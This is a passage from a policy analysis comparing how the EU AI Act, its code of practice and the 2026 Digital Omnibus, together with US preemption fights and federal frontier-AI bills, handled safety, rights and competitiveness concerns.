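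The table shows how the provisions changed between the proposal and the final act.

| Provision | Commission, 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI covered | No specific rules | Systems with possible high-risk uses | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | None | None | None | 10^25 FLOP |
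| Testing of models | None | High-risk requirements, once adapted | Evaluation involving independent experts | Evaluation and adversarial testing, with no compulsory outside expert |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Incident reports on models | None | None | None | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |

The public alarm came before the new duties in Parliament, which fits the explanation that framing shaped them. But Parliament listed risks to democracy and the environment alongside safety, so catastrophe was only part of its case.

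### The bargain of December 2023

By October 2023, negotiators were considering a tiered system that would reserve the heaviest duties for the most capable models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had used the catastrophe frame before Parliament in September, when she quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October, US President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which gave European negotiators a recent example of a compute threshold.

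France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper that November, they argued that the act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, much as IBM had told the US Senate. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what each model could do, with no penalties at first. They wanted Europe to be able to compete, and France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were training their own models.

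Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. Under Article 53 of the final act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

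The three governments did not get a voluntary system, since Article 101 allows fines, but they got some of what they wanted. Developers can use codes of practice to show compliance, and most open models below the threshold are exempt from much of the required documentation. In December 2023, the Commission thought the threshold covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha faced the heavier duties yet.

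The threshold's origin is hard to attribute to one frame. It concentrated duties on the most powerful models, so people worried about catastrophe could support it, but so could people worried about European companies, because the duties fell mainly on American ones. Neither the Council's nor Parliament's opening position included the threshold or the incident duty for models, and the institutions bargained over both in private.

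Any protection for European developers was also likely to be temporary, because reaching 10^25 operations would cost only about $7 million at the rough price quoted in the SB 1047 debate.

The threshold is more flexible than California's. Under Article 51, a model that crosses it is presumed to have the capabilities that make such models risky, but the developer can contest this under Article 52. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a smaller model might be just as dangerous, would therefore have had less force against the EU's law.

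### Two incident duties and a code of practice

The act has separate incident-reporting duties because it regulates both finished systems and the models inside them. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

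Suppose a company builds software that ranks emergency calls, using a model from a frontier developer. The software ranks a caller having a heart attack as low priority, and the caller dies. Under Article 73, the software company would have to report the death within ten days. If the model had caused the error, its developer might also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. The national authority could then check the software for similar faults, and the AI Office could check every product that used the model.

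The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the Code for the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

| Type of incident | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Models with systemic risk, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
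| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and names four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This makes the chapter closer to the catastrophe frame than the act is, because the act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights.

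The safety chapter also partly restores the role for independent experts that negotiators had left out of the act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find suitable evaluators. This commitment is weaker than the annual audit that California's legislators considered, because the evaluators test the model but do not check whether the company obeys the law.

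Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the underlying duties and show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's priorities had shifted by then. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned that excessive regulation was holding companies back. From February 2025, the Commission put forward ten "omnibus" packages to simplify EU laws on subjects as different as AI, farming, chemicals and defense, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

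The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, begins with the aim of strengthening competitiveness and reducing regulatory burdens. It then gives more specific reasons for changing the AI Act, including delays in the technical standards companies would use to meet the high-risk requirements and in setting up the national authorities and the bodies that would check compliance. "Simplification is not deregulation," a Commission official said in To Vima's *EU delays high-risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback*.

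The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature". That description understated a proposal that would remove companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. The consumer organization BEUC argued that the changes went far beyond targeted modification, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

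The other institutions used similar language. The Council's presidency called simpler AI rules "essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty" (statement reproduced in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, linked competitiveness to investment and easier use of AI. She wanted the EU to "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products" (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). Her co-negotiator, the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, emphasized rights more. When the institutions reached a deal in May 2026, he highlighted new bans on apps that create fake nude images (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*).

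Parliament approved its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Members who disliked parts of the package had a reason not to block it, since companies would otherwise have faced those duties without the standards.

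### What legislators changed

The table compares the 2024 act with the amended law. It draws on the text and stated reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and on the earlier positions that Niestadt describes.

| Duty in the 2024 act | Amended law | Outcome | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for hiring, credit, policing and similar uses | Start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 | Postponed 16 months | All three institutions: standards and other support not ready |
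| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 | Postponed 12 months | Same |
| High-risk duties for machinery | Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028 | Moved | Council and Parliament: overlap between laws |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | Same deadlines; some reports go to the AI Office | Postponed in effect | Follows from the later high-risk dates |
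| Ensuring that staff understand AI (Article 4) | Companies must support staff learning, with no guaranteed level | Weakened | Commission: burden on smaller companies; Parliament: companies should keep some duty |
| Registering systems whose providers decide they are not high-risk | Registration with less information | Weakened | Commission: disproportionate burden; Council and Parliament: still needed for accountability |
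| Standard plan for monitoring systems after sale | Plan still required, with a voluntary template | Weakened | Commission: more flexibility |
| Marking AI-generated content | Systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 | Postponed four months for those systems | Time to adapt |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Two bans added, on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Strengthened | Council and Parliament: protection from abuse |
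| Documentation, evaluation, security and incident reports for general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | No change | Untouched | Commission: already applicable |
| 10^25 threshold (Article 51) | No change | Untouched | None given |
| Commission's power to give a code of practice legal force across the EU (Article 56) | None | Deleted | Codes have limited legal effect |

The new dates are the latest ones the Commission had proposed. It wanted the duties for sensitive uses to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when to comply, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

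A company that sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the Act's requirements for it take effect can keep selling the same type and model without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in October 2027 can therefore reach new customers for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

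Establishing whether a provision survived requires reading more than its own text, as Article 73 shows. Legislators did not change its deadlines or its start date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not start until December 2027. If the software in the emergency-call example failed in December 2026, its provider would have no duty to report the death under Article 73, though the model's developer could still have to report it under Article 55.

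The registration duty applies to providers who conclude that their system, though used in a sensitive area, poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow task. The Commission wanted to delete this duty. The Council and Parliament kept it but removed from the public entry the list of countries where the system is on sale and the summary of why the provider thinks it is not high-risk. Researchers will be able to see that a company has exempted its recruitment software, and on which legal ground. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

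Legislators also changed how equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain companies' documents, which they must now request from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the act. The change may turn out to be minor, because that authority must respond without undue delay and the rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

Some of the amendments support the bias frame. A new Article 4a lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But it does not require them to look for bias, and some consumer and digital rights groups opposed it because of the risk to privacy.

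Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act still allows the EU and its member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favorable to workers. Governments could also use this provision to protect workers sooner.

Some commentators did not see the Omnibus as a retreat from regulation. Raposo (2026), who criticizes the act's demands on high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and thought the EU had mainly bought itself time. The law firm Linklaters likewise described the original proposals as modest and said negotiators had watered them down (*Omnibus agreement*). Both have a point about the text, since the main high-risk requirements remain, but the delay still matters to anyone an untested system rejects for a job in 2027.

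### Did competitiveness hurt rights more than frontier safety?

Legislators postponed duties that protect job applicants, borrowers and suspects, but kept the requirements for evaluations and incident reports for the most powerful models. This may mean that arguments about competitiveness weaken rights-based provisions more than provisions meant to prevent catastrophe.

This division is only approximate. Systemic risk includes serious harm to fundamental rights, so Article 55 is partly a rights provision. The postponed duties for lifts and medical devices mostly concern physical safety. Legislators also strengthened the bans in Article 5, many of which protect rights, in the same package that weakened the literacy duty.

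The pattern also has three simpler explanations. Standards for high-risk systems were missing, the frontier-model duties already applied, and those duties covered few companies. The next table compares each explanation with what legislators did.

| Provision and outcome | Did companies lack standards they needed? | Was the duty still to start in November 2025? | Did it cover many companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
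| High-risk duties, postponed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff literacy, weakened | No | No, in force since February 2025 | Yes |
| Registration, weakened | No | Yes | Probably |
| Existing bans, kept | No | No, in force since February 2025 | Yes |
| Frontier-model duties, untouched | Less so, because of the code of practice | No, in force since August 2025 | No |

Missing standards are the best explanation for the long postponements. A company can test its hiring software without an official standard, but it cannot know whether a regulator will accept the test. Frontier developers had the code of practice by July 2025, which reduced this uncertainty. This explanation is incomplete, because companies did not need a technical standard to train their staff or fill in a registration form.

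The model duties escaped postponement partly because of when they started. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but the model duties began a month later, and a duty is harder to postpone once companies have started complying with it. Being in force offered limited protection, however, as the literacy duty shows. Legislators could still have delayed enforcement of the model duties, but they kept 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's power to fine model developers begins.

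The Commission may have proposed relaxing the AI literacy duty mainly because it applied to every business that provided or used AI. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that its proposals for the AI Act could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, of which €222.75 million, or 52 percent, would come from relaxing the literacy duty. Article 55 covered only providers of models with systemic risk, and the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter estimated that there were 5 to 15 such companies worldwide. Weakening it would have helped a few large companies, most of them American or Chinese, and done little for small European businesses. The bans also covered many businesses, but they cost little for businesses that had no interest in the prohibited practices.

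This explanation is more compatible with the framing explanation than it seems. Legislators who want to make European companies more competitive will look first at duties that many of those companies must pay to meet. In 2023, when France and Germany had their own model developers to protect, the competitiveness argument was aimed at rules for foundation models. Two years later, the Commission aimed it mostly at duties on ordinary businesses. The competitiveness frame threatened different provisions each time because the expected costs fell on different companies.

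Missing standards could explain why the Commission proposed a delay, but not why it also proposed to remove the literacy and registration duties. Those removals fit a campaign to reduce burdens across EU law, and they are the strongest evidence that the frame had an effect of its own. But the Council and Parliament accepted the same general aim and still kept weaker versions of both duties. The frame may therefore have put the duties at risk without determining how much of them legislators cut.

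The AI Office also gained more power over frontier developers. It alone now enforces the act for many systems that a developer builds on its own model, and it can inspect company premises and impose fines. A large developer may find it easier to answer to one office than to authorities in 27 countries, so this change can serve both safety and simplification.

A wider review of the EU's digital laws could provide a better test. The Commission closed a public consultation on the review in March 2026, and Niestadt describes the review as the second step in the Commission's simplification program. The model duties are now in force, and a code exists to help developers comply. If the Commission proposes weakening Article 55 to help European companies, missing standards or an approaching start date would not explain the proposal.

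## Congress and the attempts to override state AI laws in the name of competitiveness

On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI. The ban would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its 2024 act, and California and New York from enforcing the frontier laws they adopted later in 2025. Its supporters argued that America could not win a race with China under 50 sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and President Trump and his allies then looked for other ways to override the states.

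### The race with China in both parties

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, warned as early as 2016 about losing the lead in AI to China, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. On 8 May 2025, he chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", where he argued that copying European rules would set the country back, Tech Policy Press reported. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted America to lead and pressed for faster adoption of its AI around the world, according to the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

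The day before the House vote, Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis opened a hearing on AI regulation by warning of "ceding American leadership in AI to China" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity*). Some Democrats at the hearing focused on other issues, and Lori Trahan accused Republicans of failing to protect privacy and children online (Trahan, 2025, *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*).

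*AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the race the dominant concern about AI in Congress. It contrasts Cruz's hearing with the Senate Judiciary hearing of May 2023, where senators discussed licenses and audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for regulation in 2023, but in 2025 he said requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The contrast probably exaggerates how much Congress changed, since the two hearings were in different committees with chairs from different parties. But K&L Gates' *AI Updates* (2025) describes the same worry about falling behind at hearings on defense and energy in spring 2025.

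Members agreed on the race but drew opposite policies from it. In its April 2026 analysis, Roll Call gives these examples from January hearings and the months around them:

| Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Trump administration | Less regulation of AI companies |
| Brett Guthrie, Republican | Faster permits, and a presidential power to waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries |
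| Andy Barr, Republican | More coal power for data centers |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat | Limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China |
| Brian Mast, Republican | Security mechanisms in certain chips to verify their location |

The last two proposals would put new restrictions on American companies, so the competitiveness frame does not by itself favor deregulation. It leads members to want fewer rules if they think the country will win by building faster, and more if they think it will win by keeping hardware from China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but people used the narrative "to unlock" other policies, including preemption, that Congress should judge on their merits.

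### From the House clause to the Senate vote

House Republicans put the moratorium in a section of Trump's tax and spending bill on modernizing federal computer systems (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The House passed the bill 215–214. Like Newsom's veto of SB 1047, that vote is weak evidence about any single provision, because members were also voting on taxes and border policy.

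Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states", but he doubted that the moratorium could get through Senate procedure. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority but restricts it to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws did not qualify, so Cruz made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal money.

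Cruz's first version of the moratorium would have kept states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband program, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A later version applied only to a new $500 million fund. Cantwell disputed that this was a real concession. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, her staff argued that the commerce secretary could withhold a state's existing broadband money until the state accepted the new funds and the moratorium attached to them.

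On 29 June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had planned to remove the moratorium. They shortened it to five years and exempted certain laws, including some on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn said the deal would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", as Axios (2025) reported. She abandoned the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to delete the moratorium. The amendment passed early on 1 July.

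The Senate's 99-1 vote to delete the moratorium makes it look less popular than it was. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for deletion, the amendment needed only four Republicans to pass. Once those four were certain, other senators had little reason to vote to keep a moratorium that would be deleted anyway. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz himself voted for deletion and that the only vote against it came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill. The moratorium failed because a few Republicans defected, so their reasons explain the result better than the margin does.

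### What divided the Republicans

Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, explained on the night of the deal why it would probably not protect the act. The text exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws not specifically about AI, and listed child safety and likeness rights as examples. But these laws were exempt only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is almost entirely about AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A company facing enforcement could have argued in court that the exemption did not apply.

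Children's groups, songwriters and two right-wing commentators, Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, made similar complaints the next day. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal. The timing is consistent with this criticism having ended the deal, although she may also have heard privately from Tennessee's music industry or its governor.

State authority mattered to a wider group. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Republican dissenters also raised concerns about deepfakes and jobs, according to The Markup (2025).

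Few people seem to have argued that the moratorium would leave the country exposed to catastrophe. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes 24 statements against the deal, from groups as different as the ACLU, a dockworkers' union and a church ministry. They mention children, artists, discrimination, jobs, robocalls and self-driving cars, but none mentions weapons or loss of control. Cantwell's office chose the quotations to win votes, so they are better evidence of which arguments it expected to persuade senators than of everything opponents believed. Although these arguments were about other harms, they helped preserve the states' power to pass laws about catastrophe.

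Neither party control nor lobbying easily explains the moratorium's defeat. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, and the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), but the states and the music industry are also experienced lobbies. Both sides claimed to be helping America lead, so senators could not use the competitiveness frame to decide which side to join. After the vote, Cantwell, an opponent of the moratorium, said the result would allow Congress to write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI" and still protects consumers. Cruz listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium".

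### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, reports that Trump warned China would catch up unless the United States had one federal standard. Republican opponents included two governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. On 2 December, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. The measure's text was never clear, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), so it is unclear which state laws it would have spared.

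The defense bill seemed well suited to an argument about a rival power, and Congress used it to pass many other AI measures, including some on competition with China (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). But members who accepted that competition as a reason to act on AI still refused to accept it as a reason to override state laws. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failed attempts at an override to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

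On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he used indirect pressure. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some broadband money, the same kind of threat that had angered Republican senators in June.

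The order put at risk even the disclosure and incident-reporting duties left in California's and New York's frontier laws. The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information, and the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules.

Trump also instructed his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would not override state AI laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Other topics could be added. These exemptions applied only to the bill, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the commerce secretary from calling one onerous.

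### Which state laws each proposal spared

The White House released its recommendations on 20 March 2026. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, summarized the administration's priorities as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Blackburn had named child safety and creators when she made her deal with Cruz. The table compares the exemptions in that deal, in the order's instructions for the draft law, and in the White House (2026) recommendations.

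| Kind of state law | Deal of June 2025 | Order of December 2025 | Recommendations of March 2026 | Concern that protected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Spared if its burden on AI was not "undue or disproportionate" | Spared | Spared if generally applicable | Children |
| Voices and likenesses | Spared on the same condition | Not listed | Not listed, but a federal law proposed | Artists' rights |
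| Fraud and unfair business practices | Spared on the same condition | Not listed | Spared if generally applicable | Consumer protection |
| Location of data centers | No specific exemption, except for rules that streamline approval | Spared, except from general permitting reforms | Zoning laws spared | State authority and local costs |
| State governments' own use of AI | No specific exemption, except for rules that streamline procurement | Spared | Spared | State authority |
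| Discrimination rules specific to AI | Not spared | Not spared, and Colorado's act criticized by name | No specific exemption | None |
| Safety duties for AI developers | Not spared | Not spared | States barred from regulating AI development | None |

The exemption for state child safety laws was narrower in March than in December. Trump had told his advisers not to propose overriding state AI laws on child safety, but they recommended sparing only laws that apply generally rather than to AI alone. A ban on child sexual abuse material would qualify, because it covers photographs as well as AI images. A Minnesota proposal to keep minors off companion chatbots might not, because it applies only to AI. The White House wanted Congress to pass federal child safety rules, including age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm.

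The White House recommendations to Congress did not exempt state frontier safety laws from preemption or propose a comparable federal replacement. The closest recommendation was that national security agencies should be able to understand frontier models and plan for the concerns they raise, in consultation with developers. The White House did not ask Congress to require incident reports or published safety frameworks, and it opposed creating a new AI regulator. If Congress passed such a law, California and New York would probably lose most of the provisions that survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

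### Whose objections produced exemptions

Opponents' concerns explain most of the exemptions, but some opponents had more influence than others. Civil rights groups and unions fought the moratorium because it would suspend laws against discriminatory AI and protections for workers, but neither won an exemption for those laws. Child safety, artists' rights and state authority mattered to Republicans whose votes the White House needed, while most members who cared about bias were Democrats who would have voted no anyway. Some Republicans also raised concerns about jobs, but the recommendations offered workers only training and more research.

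Cost to AI companies could explain part of the same pattern. A state's rules for its own purchases do not restrict what a developer sells to anyone else, whereas Colorado's 2024 act and the frontier laws put duties directly on companies. But cost does not explain why the White House proposed new federal duties on child safety, since companies would have to pay to meet those too. Concessions to particular Republicans explain the child safety duties better.

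Even with the exemptions, the recommendations faced "long odds" in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). By June, the White House was offering a more explicit trade, described in The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in return, pass age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act on AI imitations of people. Blackburn, who had helped defeat one moratorium a year earlier, was leading the work on the text of this shorter one, which suggests that she had objected less to overriding the states than to leaving children and artists without protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a separate draft with the same time limit, written by the Republican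 Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who had attacked her colleagues' record on children the day before the House passed the first moratorium.

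## Congress and the frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, less than three months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the federal government test the most powerful AI models itself. Over the next fourteen months, other members of Congress produced at least four more plans for regulating frontier developers. The sponsors mostly agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe, but disagreed about who should test the models and whether states could set stricter rules.

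### Five plans

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley's November bill on AI layoffs would require only reporting. This fits the idea that the problem legislators have in mind influences the remedy they choose.

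The next major proposal followed what *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls a "remarkable shift" in Washington. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI then began to take them seriously. Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and days later, on 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act. They followed it in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act.

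The table compares the five plans. A dash means no known provision.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Senate draft, September 2026 | SAFE AI Act, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Federal testing of the most powerful models | Innovation, protection from emerging risks, US leadership | Protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules, US leadership | Prevention of catastrophic risks | Federal safety requirements for frontier AI |
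| Scope | Developers above a compute threshold | Frontier developers, with main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Models over 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties based on revenue and AI spending | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Frontier models |
| Evaluation or audit | By the Energy Department, before release | Audits and private verifiers | Annual audits, plus licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Under negotiation | Outside check on developers' work |
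| Incident reports | – | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | – | Required |
| Enforcement | No release without testing | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, plus emergency orders | Power to block a release | Civil penalties and emergency powers |
| State law | – | Laws on AI development overridden for three years | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk overridden, with no end date | Overridden | States can go further |
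| Form | Bill | Discussion draft | Bill | Unpublished draft | Outline |

### From the June draft to the July bill

The June draft was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Obernolte and Trahan released it for comment. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports objections from industry, civil society and labor groups, but calls the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

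Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the June draft's frontier safety provisions as a separate bill. The differences between the two texts show what the sponsors were willing to change, but they do not count as provisions surviving or failing, because the draft was never a bill.

Some duties became stricter. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the deadline for reporting critical incidents fell from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York. Much of the bill comes from the state laws it would replace, including New York's rule that the reporting period starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and California's requirement for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

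The July bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower rights, which covered the whole AI industry and which employees could not sign away. It does let members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

The draft had also authorized $100 million a year for three years for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and allowed it to pay technical experts above normal government rates. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the work to a new under secretary of commerce, whose office gets no section of its own. That official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The bill would charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

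The scope test also changed between June and July. The June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that earns $200 million a year and has spent $2 billion in that time would have been exempt from the main duties under the June draft but would be subject to them under the July bill. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion of investors' money but sold almost nothing would still be exempt from them.

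The under secretary could raise these thresholds and the compute threshold, but not lower them. Yet the bill would require the under secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to cover the dangerous smaller models that Newsom worried about in 2024.

### A safety standard that counts benefits

The bill's central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, the test is:

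expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 5 percent, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened.

This definition builds part of the case for innovation into the safety standard, because it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. The people who would suffer in a disaster may not be the ones who benefit from the model. But the federal test at least specifies what a verifier has to weigh, which the phrase "unreasonable risk" in New York's deleted release ban did not.

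### Who checks the developers

The bill would require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would need an annual audit to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, a requirement much like the one California's legislators deleted from SB 53. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still get a bad report from its IVO.

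Suppose an IVO finds that a company's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate. It sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO has seven more to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

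However, no section expressly requires the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The under secretary can order another assessment, and the rules for IVOs must deal with "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow officials to demand changes. But the July text gives officials no explicit power to order a particular repair when the danger is serious but not imminent.

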